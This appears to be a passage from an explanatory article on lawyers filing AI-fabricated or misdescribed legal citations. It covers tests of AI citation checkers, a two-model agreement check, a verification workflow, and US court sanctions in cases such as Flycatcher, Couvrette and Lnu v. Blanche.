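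Misrepresented content is harder to catch because the system has to read and understand the decision. GPT-5 spent over a third of its steps searching inside opinions it had already found, more than any other model in the agent test, and had the best recall for quotations and holdings. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Most excerpts had only a few citations, while the longest brief in the researchers' collection had over 1,000. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed.

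The system also found more than ten typing errors that human lawyers had left in the original briefs, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Charlotin is developing his own AI checker, but he said in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times that he could not guarantee it would be free of mistakes.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir tried a check that takes less work on his multiple-choice questions about court holdings. Two models answer each question separately. The user accepts the answer if they agree, and otherwise a person reviews it.

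He paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with the decision model pplx-decider on 3,720 questions.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The agreement rule halved the wrong citations, while adding about 1% to the cost of running the models. In exchange, a person had to review many more questions where the right holding had been available all along. Demir weighs the two kinds of error with a simple formula:

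cost = k × wrong citations + reviews

Here k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. His figures give the following losses per 100 questions.

| k | Gemini alone | With the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The agreement rule is better once k is above about 1.1, and most lawyers would surely set k higher. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

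The formula undercounts the work because it counts a review only if the right holding was among the options. A person would also spend time on questions where the models disagreed and no option was right. 9.4% is still a lot of wrong citations. Two models can make the same mistake, as all six generative models did in the *In re Bernal* example. Demir's test also gave both models a fixed list of real holdings, so it does not show that two chatbots can reliably check a whole brief. Amir Mostafavi used four chatbots on his brief in *Noland*, and the false quotations remained.

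### Separating the research from the argument

Many of these failures began when a lawyer asked for support before knowing whether any existed. Once the brief contains a sentence, a missing authority looks like a gap to fill. It is safer to finish the research first:

1. Ask what the law is, without saying which side you represent or which answer you want.
2. Search separately for authority that goes against you.
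3. Tell the tool that "none found" is an acceptable answer.
4. Open every decision in a database or law report, and check that it exists, contains the quoted words, supports the point and is still good law.
5. Write the argument from the decisions that pass, and repeat the fourth step after any AI tool has changed the text.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In Chen and colleagues' test, allowing the models to express uncertainty did not make their citations more accurate, so the third step can't replace the fourth. The case for a neutral question rests more on reasoning than on experiment. Opening the decision has the strongest support, because Wilner, Avianca's lawyers and the clerk in *Brooks* all found the errors that way.

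In the *Lacey* privilege dispute, a neutral question would be, "When are an insurer's internal claims notes privileged in California? Give decisions on both sides, or tell me if you find none." The lawyer would then search for decisions upholding an insurer's claim of privilege over such notes, since State Farm would cite them.

Suppose the tool returns the authority that Lacey's lawyers used, *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, 164 Cal.App.3d 476, 489 (1985). According to their brief, the decision states that internal claims materials "are not privileged unless they are written by or at the direction of counsel". Most of the results of the fourth step come from Wilner's orders.

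| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Yes. Wilner found it on Westlaw. |
| Does it contain the quotation? | No. The quoted words are not in the opinion. |
| Does it support the point? | Not through that quotation. A genuine sentence, on page 483, says that courts construe privilege strictly because it suppresses relevant facts. |
| Is it still good law? | The lawyer would need a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case. |

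The real sentence is much less useful than the invented one because it supports a narrow reading of privilege in general but does not mention insurers or claims notes. If the decision is still good law, the lawyers could cite page 483 for the general rule and look for another authority on claims notes, or admit that they are extending the rule to cover them. Their revised brief used the real sentence but still gave the page as 489, which suggests that they had not checked the new citation carefully either.

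*Booth v. Allstate* would fail the first check. Wilner entered the citation, then searched Westlaw's California and Ninth Circuit databases for a case with both names in the title, and found nothing. Both searches are worthwhile, because searching by name would find a real case even if a mistyped volume number made the citation search fail.

Honest research might have helped Lacey. Wilner said the false citations "weren't too far off the mark" on the substance of the law, but he considered this a weak excuse for filing them.

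### What strict checking costs

One objection to strict checking is that it will throw out real cases. Of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from older briefs, CourtListener had no record of 2,854, or about 10%. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. If five of a brief's 100 citations were invented, about ten of the genuine ones would also be missing from CourtListener, so about two-thirds of the missing citations would be real.

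Software makes this mistake too. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 reported 25%, partly because it looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion citing the same case. A lawyer who deleted everything the software flagged could lose good authorities and weaken an honest argument.

A lawyer who can't find a cited case should treat it as unverified and consider what kind of citation it is. The absence of a Westlaw number from a free database is only weak evidence that the case was invented, but anyone can check a Federal Reporter citation by opening the volume in a law library. Either way, the lawyer should not file the citation until somebody has read the decision. This may occasionally deprive a client of a real case, but a lawyer who has never seen the case can't honestly say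 what it decided.

The more serious objection is that many people cannot open the sources. PACER, the system for US federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. In the Princeton test, 19.9% of the opinions the software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results for pincites. Liu and colleagues worry that people without lawyers will give up on AI if courts keep raising penalties but don't give them a reliable way to check citations.

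Canadians can check many citations on CanLII, a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage of decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Americans without a subscription to a legal database can check some citations on CourtListener, but it does not record whether a precedent is still good law. They could quote a real decision accurately and describe it fairly without knowing that a higher court has overturned it.

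## What have courts punished, and has it reduced the problem?

Courts have punished lawyers for filing authorities they had not read, and have been harsher on those who then misled the judge about where the citations came from. The number of known cases keeps rising, so the penalties have not solved the problem, though they may have slowed its growth.

### The offence is filing, not using AI

Judges rarely object to AI itself. In its order in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting. It generally makes no difference whether a chatbot or the lawyer made up a false citation.

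The order disciplined Mike Sethi and William Rounds, who had represented a family seeking asylum. Sethi's opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. His reply brief cited a real case, *Singh v. Gonzales*, to show that minor translation errors do not make an asylum seeker not credible, but *Singh* concerns a late request to reopen a case. Unlicensed law graduates had written the legal arguments, and neither Sethi nor Rounds normally checked the graduates' citations.

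The two lawyers argued that the false citations supported points that were not decisive or "hotly contested". The judges answered that every claim in a brief, however minor, needs real authority or an honest argument for changing the law. They also thought it irrelevant that other cases might support the same points. One of the misattributed quotations does appear in a different decision, but the judges thought this only proved that Sethi could have cited it correctly.

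The family also had a viable case. The Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour in November 2025, seven months before it disciplined their lawyers.

The judges suggested that misdescribed cases may prove more dangerous than invented ones in the long run, because they are harder to notice. (The order contains a small error of this kind. It gives Westlaw's tool the 17% hallucination rate from Magesh and colleagues' study and Lexis's tool the 33% rate, when the study found the reverse.)

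### When does a judge have to find bad faith?

Under Rule 11, an opponent seeking sanctions must first send the filer the motion and wait 21 days, which gives the filer time to withdraw the paper. The filer gets no such chance when a judge imposes sanctions unprompted, but in federal courts in New York the judge must then find "subjective bad faith", as Judge Failla explained in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* in February 2026. The same standard applies when a judge relies on the court's inherent power, its general authority to control its own cases.

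Subjective bad faith depends on what the lawyer knew or intended, so carelessness alone is not enough. The court therefore did not penalize David Schwartz, who had believed that Michael Cohen's fake cases came from a respected colleague.

A lawyer can act in bad faith without knowing that a case is fake. Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a judge may treat someone as knowing a fact if they realised it was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. If David Schwartz had known that the cases came from a chatbot, and that chatbots often invent cases, his decision not to open them would have looked much more like conscious avoidance than misplaced trust.

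This defence gets weaker as the risk becomes better known. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so." In April 2026, a federal judge in Albany, New York, fined a lawyer $1,500, treating his failure to keep fabricated citations out of a brief as bad faith, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $1,500 Sanction Over Fabricated Cites* (2026). Even if earlier penalties have not changed how lawyers work, the publicity around them has probably made it easier for courts to punish later offenders.

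Federal appeals courts can also discipline a lawyer under an appellate rule that covers "conduct unbecoming" a member of the court's bar and violations of court rules. Both Elrod's court and the Ninth Circuit used it. The Ninth Circuit held that Sethi had breached his duties of competence and diligence simply by signing briefs whose authorities he had not read.

### How Flycatcher ended in a default judgment

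Steven Feldman kept filing false citations after another lawyer and then the judge had warned him. He represented Affable Avenue, which the Flycatcher companies had sued for trademark infringement and other claims. On 20 June 2025 he asked Judge Failla to dismiss the suit. By his own later count, 14 of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the problem first. He found at least 13 non-existent cases, and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull emailed him a list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to "run" a new draft, apparently meaning that MacMull should check its citations. Feldman also falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull told Failla on 26 June.

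Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not penalise him. In his response, he compared lawyers to the scribes of an ancient Assyrian library and quoted *Fahrenheit 451*. He also argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and supported this with a quotation, attributed to *Mata*, about their failure to be forthcoming. The quotation is not in *Mata*, but Failla searched for it on Google and found it in an online article about the case.

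The judge warned Feldman again and scheduled a hearing. Two weeks before it, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C." and an earlier ruling that it had supposedly upheld, neither of which exists. One citation belongs to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute over the legal meaning of "retail pet stores". The case he meant, a New York decision with a similar name, already appeared in several of the parties' papers, including one of his own.

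The *Himmelstein* citation is unusual because Feldman was arguing against the case, which he cited as the one *Flycatcher* was relying on. The real decision was also readily available, so a wish for helpful precedent does not explain the error well. Failla's simpler explanation was that Feldman had used AI to produce the citation and never checked it.

At the hearing in August, Feldman said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review: he ran some arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He suggested that these checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him, partly because his account kept changing, and concluded that AI had generated the false citations before the checks. On either account, the reviews left false citations in the brief. Feldman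 admitted that he had not fully checked it himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis for free at a bar association library, but said he did not have time.

Ending a case as a punishment is an extreme step, so Failla considered five factors:

- whether the misconduct was intentional
- how much it had harmed others in the case
- whether it formed a pattern
- whether and when the lawyer had corrected it
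- whether it was likely to happen again

All five counted against Feldman, and on 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable. Affable therefore lost without a ruling on its defences, and the court will decide later how much it owes. Failla also let MacMull apply for legal fees from Feldman.

Failla relied on the principle that a client is bound by its lawyer's actions, and did not find that Affable had any part in the false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. That may eventually compensate the company, but Affable first has to bear the loss and pay for another lawsuit.

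### Couvrette and the arguments that outlived their citations

Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) describes in detail the two sanctions orders in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute between Joanne Couvrette and two of her brothers over a family winery in Oregon. Couvrette's lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practised in California and had taken the case for free. Between January and May 2025, her side filed three briefs that cited 15 non-existent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real authorities.

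Lawyers for Couvrette's brothers pointed out the first two fake cases in April. Her side filed a list of corrections that did not acknowledge them, and a week later filed a brief with six more. When the brothers' lawyers asked for sanctions, Brigandi filed amended versions that left out the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law they had been cited for, now without citations.

In one place, the only change was to remove the quotation marks around a false quotation from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. The invented words then read as the brief's own account of the law. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke wrote, "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup."

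A lawyer who learns a rule from a case and then discovers that the case does not exist no longer has a reason to believe the rule, and needs to find it in another source or stop relying on it. In *Couvrette*, the amended briefs kept the statements of law even though apparently nobody had verified them. Whoever prepared those briefs seems to have treated the citations as decoration for claims they would make regardless.

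Something similar happened in *Lacey*, where the lawyers kept a sentence about California courts and changed the case cited for it. In *Lnu*, Sethi also replaced fake cases with real ones, telling the Ninth Circuit that he had meant to cite *Udo v. Garland* instead of "Eduardo v. Garland", and *Lai v. Holder* instead of "Lay v. Holder". Neither *Udo* nor *Lai* supports the point for which he had cited the fake case. He also asked to change "affidavits" to "corroboration" in one sentence, perhaps because *Lai* does not mention affidavits. The judges inferred that he and Rounds had looked for the closest real names to hide where the fake cases came from.

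These corrections are better evidence about the lawyers than about the AI tools. A model may have written each claim and its citation together, so the claim may not have come first. Some of the unsupported claims may also state the law accurately, but a judge who receives the corrected brief can't tell which ones do, and is less likely to find out without a citation to look up.

Completely rewriting the brief may not help the filer either. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), an Oregon appellate court struck a brief with fabricated quotations and refused to accept a replacement, because it was so different that the other side, which had already answered the first brief, would have had to respond again.

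#### Who paid, and why so much

Judge Clarke struck Couvrette's briefs and permanently dismissed her claims in December 2025. After a further order in March 2026, the two lawyers on her side owed $110,204.38. Vaquill reports that this was the largest financial penalty among the US entries in Charlotin's database as of October 2026.

| Who owes it | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Brigandi | Fine for 15 fake cases at $500 each and eight false quotations at $1,000 each | $15,500.00 |
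| Brigandi | 85% of the opponents' legal fees | $80,498.72 |
| Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer | 15% of the opponents' legal fees | $14,205.66 |
| Total | | $110,204.38 |

Most of the total in *Couvrette* therefore reflects what the false citations cost the other side. It is 22 times the flat $5,000 that the lawyers paid in *Mata*, but that doesn't mean the conduct was judged 22 times as bad. Clarke did describe both the conduct and the penalties as extreme, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog.

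Murphy had not written or signed the briefs. Clarke held that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to verify a visiting lawyer's citations but must take a meaningful part in the case, and Murphy had chosen to exercise no oversight.

Unlike Affable, Couvrette lost her claims partly because of her own conduct. Clarke found that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and LexBlog reports that he cited "persuasive" evidence that she wrote them. She and Brigandi had several opportunities to explain but did not, and Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes", according to the ABA Journal. He could not fine her because Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine a client for the legal arguments in papers their lawyer files.

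Brigandi had not paid the $15,500 by June 2026, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

### Does honesty reduce the penalty?

In *Fletcher*, Judge Elrod and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief by Heather Hersh. They did not list any invented cases. The brief said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld one. One of the false quotations was attributed to her opponent's brief.

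Hersh first told the judges she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She later named several free legal websites, but the judges checked them and did not find the quotations. She did not admit using AI until they asked her directly, and then said it had only helped her organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. They did not believe her. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lower if she had accepted responsibility.

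As in *Lnu*, the false support appeared in an appeal that succeeded. Hersh was defending her colleague Shawn Jaffer and their firm against penalties for suing without a proper investigation, and the Fifth Circuit cancelled those penalties in January 2026.

Sethi and Rounds were less honest, and for longer. Sethi called the fake cases "typographical errors". Rounds told the judges three times at the hearing that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that somebody might have. The Ninth Circuit fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months, attributing the severity to their repeated lack of candour. The judges also said that to correct such an error honestly, a lawyer must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the error and disclose how it came about. Quietly replacing a fake case with a real one is not enough, because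 the lawyer has not withdrawn the earlier claim that the fake case was real.

The outcomes of six cases fit this account only loosely.

| Case | Response after the challenge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Witkin v. McGreevy* (Oregon Supreme Court) | The party admitted using AI and accounted for every citation | $500, with permission to file a new response |
| *Wadsworth* | Rudwin Ayala was candid, and his side withdrew the motions and paid the opponents' fees | $3,000 for Ayala, who also lost permission to appear in the case |
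| *Fletcher* | Evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Lnu* | Denials and misleading corrections | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| *Flycatcher* | Changing explanations and more false citations | Default judgment against the client |
| *Couvrette* | An attempted cover-up, then silence | $110,204.38 and dismissal of the client's claims |

The details of *Witkin* come from a State of Oregon notice, and those of *Wadsworth* from Vaquill. Ayala was honest but paid a larger fine than Hersh, so the size of a fine is a poor guide to how a judge viewed the lawyer's candour. Suspensions and lost cases are more clearly linked to candour. But the courts and the numbers of errors differed, and the lawyers who behaved worst afterwards had often filed more false citations too.

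An Oregon appeal allows a more precise comparison because the court had a fixed scale of fines. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026), the lawyer had filed at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, for which the scale set a minimum fine of $16,500. The Oregon Court of Appeals reduced this by about 39%, to $10,000. The court cited his detailed explanation and new office procedures, but also that he had responded before the scale existed, so candour accounts for only part of the reduction.

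### Do the rules cover misdescribed cases?

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text for accuracy. That check would have covered misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. The court dropped the proposal after receiving 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. In 2026, Elrod still considered the existing rules "well equipped", though she thought the problem was getting worse.

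A December 2025 advisory note to one of the Ninth Circuit's rules explains that whoever signs a filing confirms that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its accuracy, however it was prepared. That responsibility plainly covers descriptions of real cases.

The court also ordered that, for two years, lawyers at Sethi's firm disclose any use of generative AI in each filing and certify, under penalty of perjury, that the signing lawyer has reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority". A brief that cited *Singh* for a point the case never discusses would break the ordinary rules but might satisfy this certification, because *Singh* exists. A better certification would also state that the lawyer has read every cited authority and that each one supports the point it is cited for.

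Oregon's scale of fines, which its Court of Appeals set in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* in December 2025, does cover misdescription:

fine = $500 × false citations + $1,000 × false quotations or statements of law

A false account of what the law is costs twice as much as an invented case.

California's State Bar, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, takes a similarly broad view in its guidance. As the Ninth Circuit quotes it, competence requires more than "the mere detection and elimination of false AI-generated results". The bar has also begun to prosecute. In spring 2026 it charged two lawyers over false AI-generated content and settled with a third, who agreed to a suspension, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the charges against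 both lawyers include moral turpitude, a term for serious dishonesty. These charges are not findings of misconduct. Still, lawyers are likely to worry more about a threat to their licence than about a fine of a few thousand dollars.

### Have the penalties worked?

The raw counts have risen every year since 2023. Vaquill counted the US entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. In February 2026, Elrod found 239 such entries in total, and less than eight months later Vaquill found more than twice as many.

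These figures count known cases, which depend on three things:

known cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false authorities × share that a court catches and writes about

Penalties are supposed to reduce the second of these factors. The daily rate of known cases so far in 2026 is about 2.2 times the 2025 rate. This increase doesn't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful, because nobody has measured how much the other two factors grew. The figures in the first two columns of the table below are hypothetical.

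| Growth in AI-assisted filings | Growth in the share caught | Implied change in the share with false authorities |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | More than doubled |
| 50% | 50% | About the same |
| 100% | 100% | Fell by about 44% |

The last row is possible, so the same rise in known cases could hide a real improvement in how carefully each lawyer checks.

The delay between filing and ruling also makes the penalties look less effective than they may be. Couvrette's side filed its three briefs between January and May 2025, and Clarke ruled on them that December. Feldman filed his between June and August 2025, and Failla ruled the following February. Many of the 2026 entries must likewise concern papers that lawyers filed before either ruling. Counting by filing date would be a fairer test than counting by decision date.

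Individual cases show more directly that warnings can fail. Feldman filed more fake cases while waiting for a hearing about earlier ones. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Order Striking Petition for Writ of Mandamus* describes people who blamed their errors on a service called "LegalAI". Less than 12 hours after being ordered to explain themselves, they filed a declaration that cited at least four more non-existent cases.

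In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case but decided not to fine her. She swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. She filed her reply brief in *Fletcher* about three months later.

These examples are memorable partly because the lawyers filed fabricated citations again. Lawyers who were penalized once and then started reading the cases they cited would not appear in the records a second time, so the examples show that a warning doesn't always work, but not how often it does.

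Clarke worried about a different weakness. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the price of a fake case might decide that it is worth paying. He therefore added the opponents' fees to the fine. The reasoning can be written as a condition for a penalty to deter someone who calculates in this way:

chance of being caught × penalty > value of the time saved

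Suppose a lawyer saves two hours, worth $600, by not checking a brief that contains one fake case, and courts catch one such case in five. The penalty would have to exceed $3,000 to make checking worthwhile, six times the amount set by Oregon's scale for one false citation. If courts caught four in five, a penalty of just over $750 would be enough. Better detection can therefore deter as well as much larger fines, without ruining the few lawyers who get caught. In practice most penalties are small. LexBlog describes the usual punishment as something like a warning, a voided brief or a six-hour training session.

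A larger fine will not deter someone who believes that a chatbot searches a legal database, unless they hear about the fine and understand why it was imposed. Professional discipline also doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, who account for most of the US entries, but judges can still order them to pay. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, a federal court in Mississippi ordered a man who represented himself to pay what Amazon had spent responding to his fabricated citations.

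Oregon could provide a better test because its scale of fines has a clear starting date. Researchers could check random samples of briefs from before and after December 2025, in Oregon and in a neighbouring state without a scale. If the share with false authorities rose from 2% to 3% in Oregon but from 2% to 5% in the other state, the scale might have prevented about two percentage points of the increase. Counting only the cases courts had noticed would make Oregon look worse than before, even if the fines had helped.
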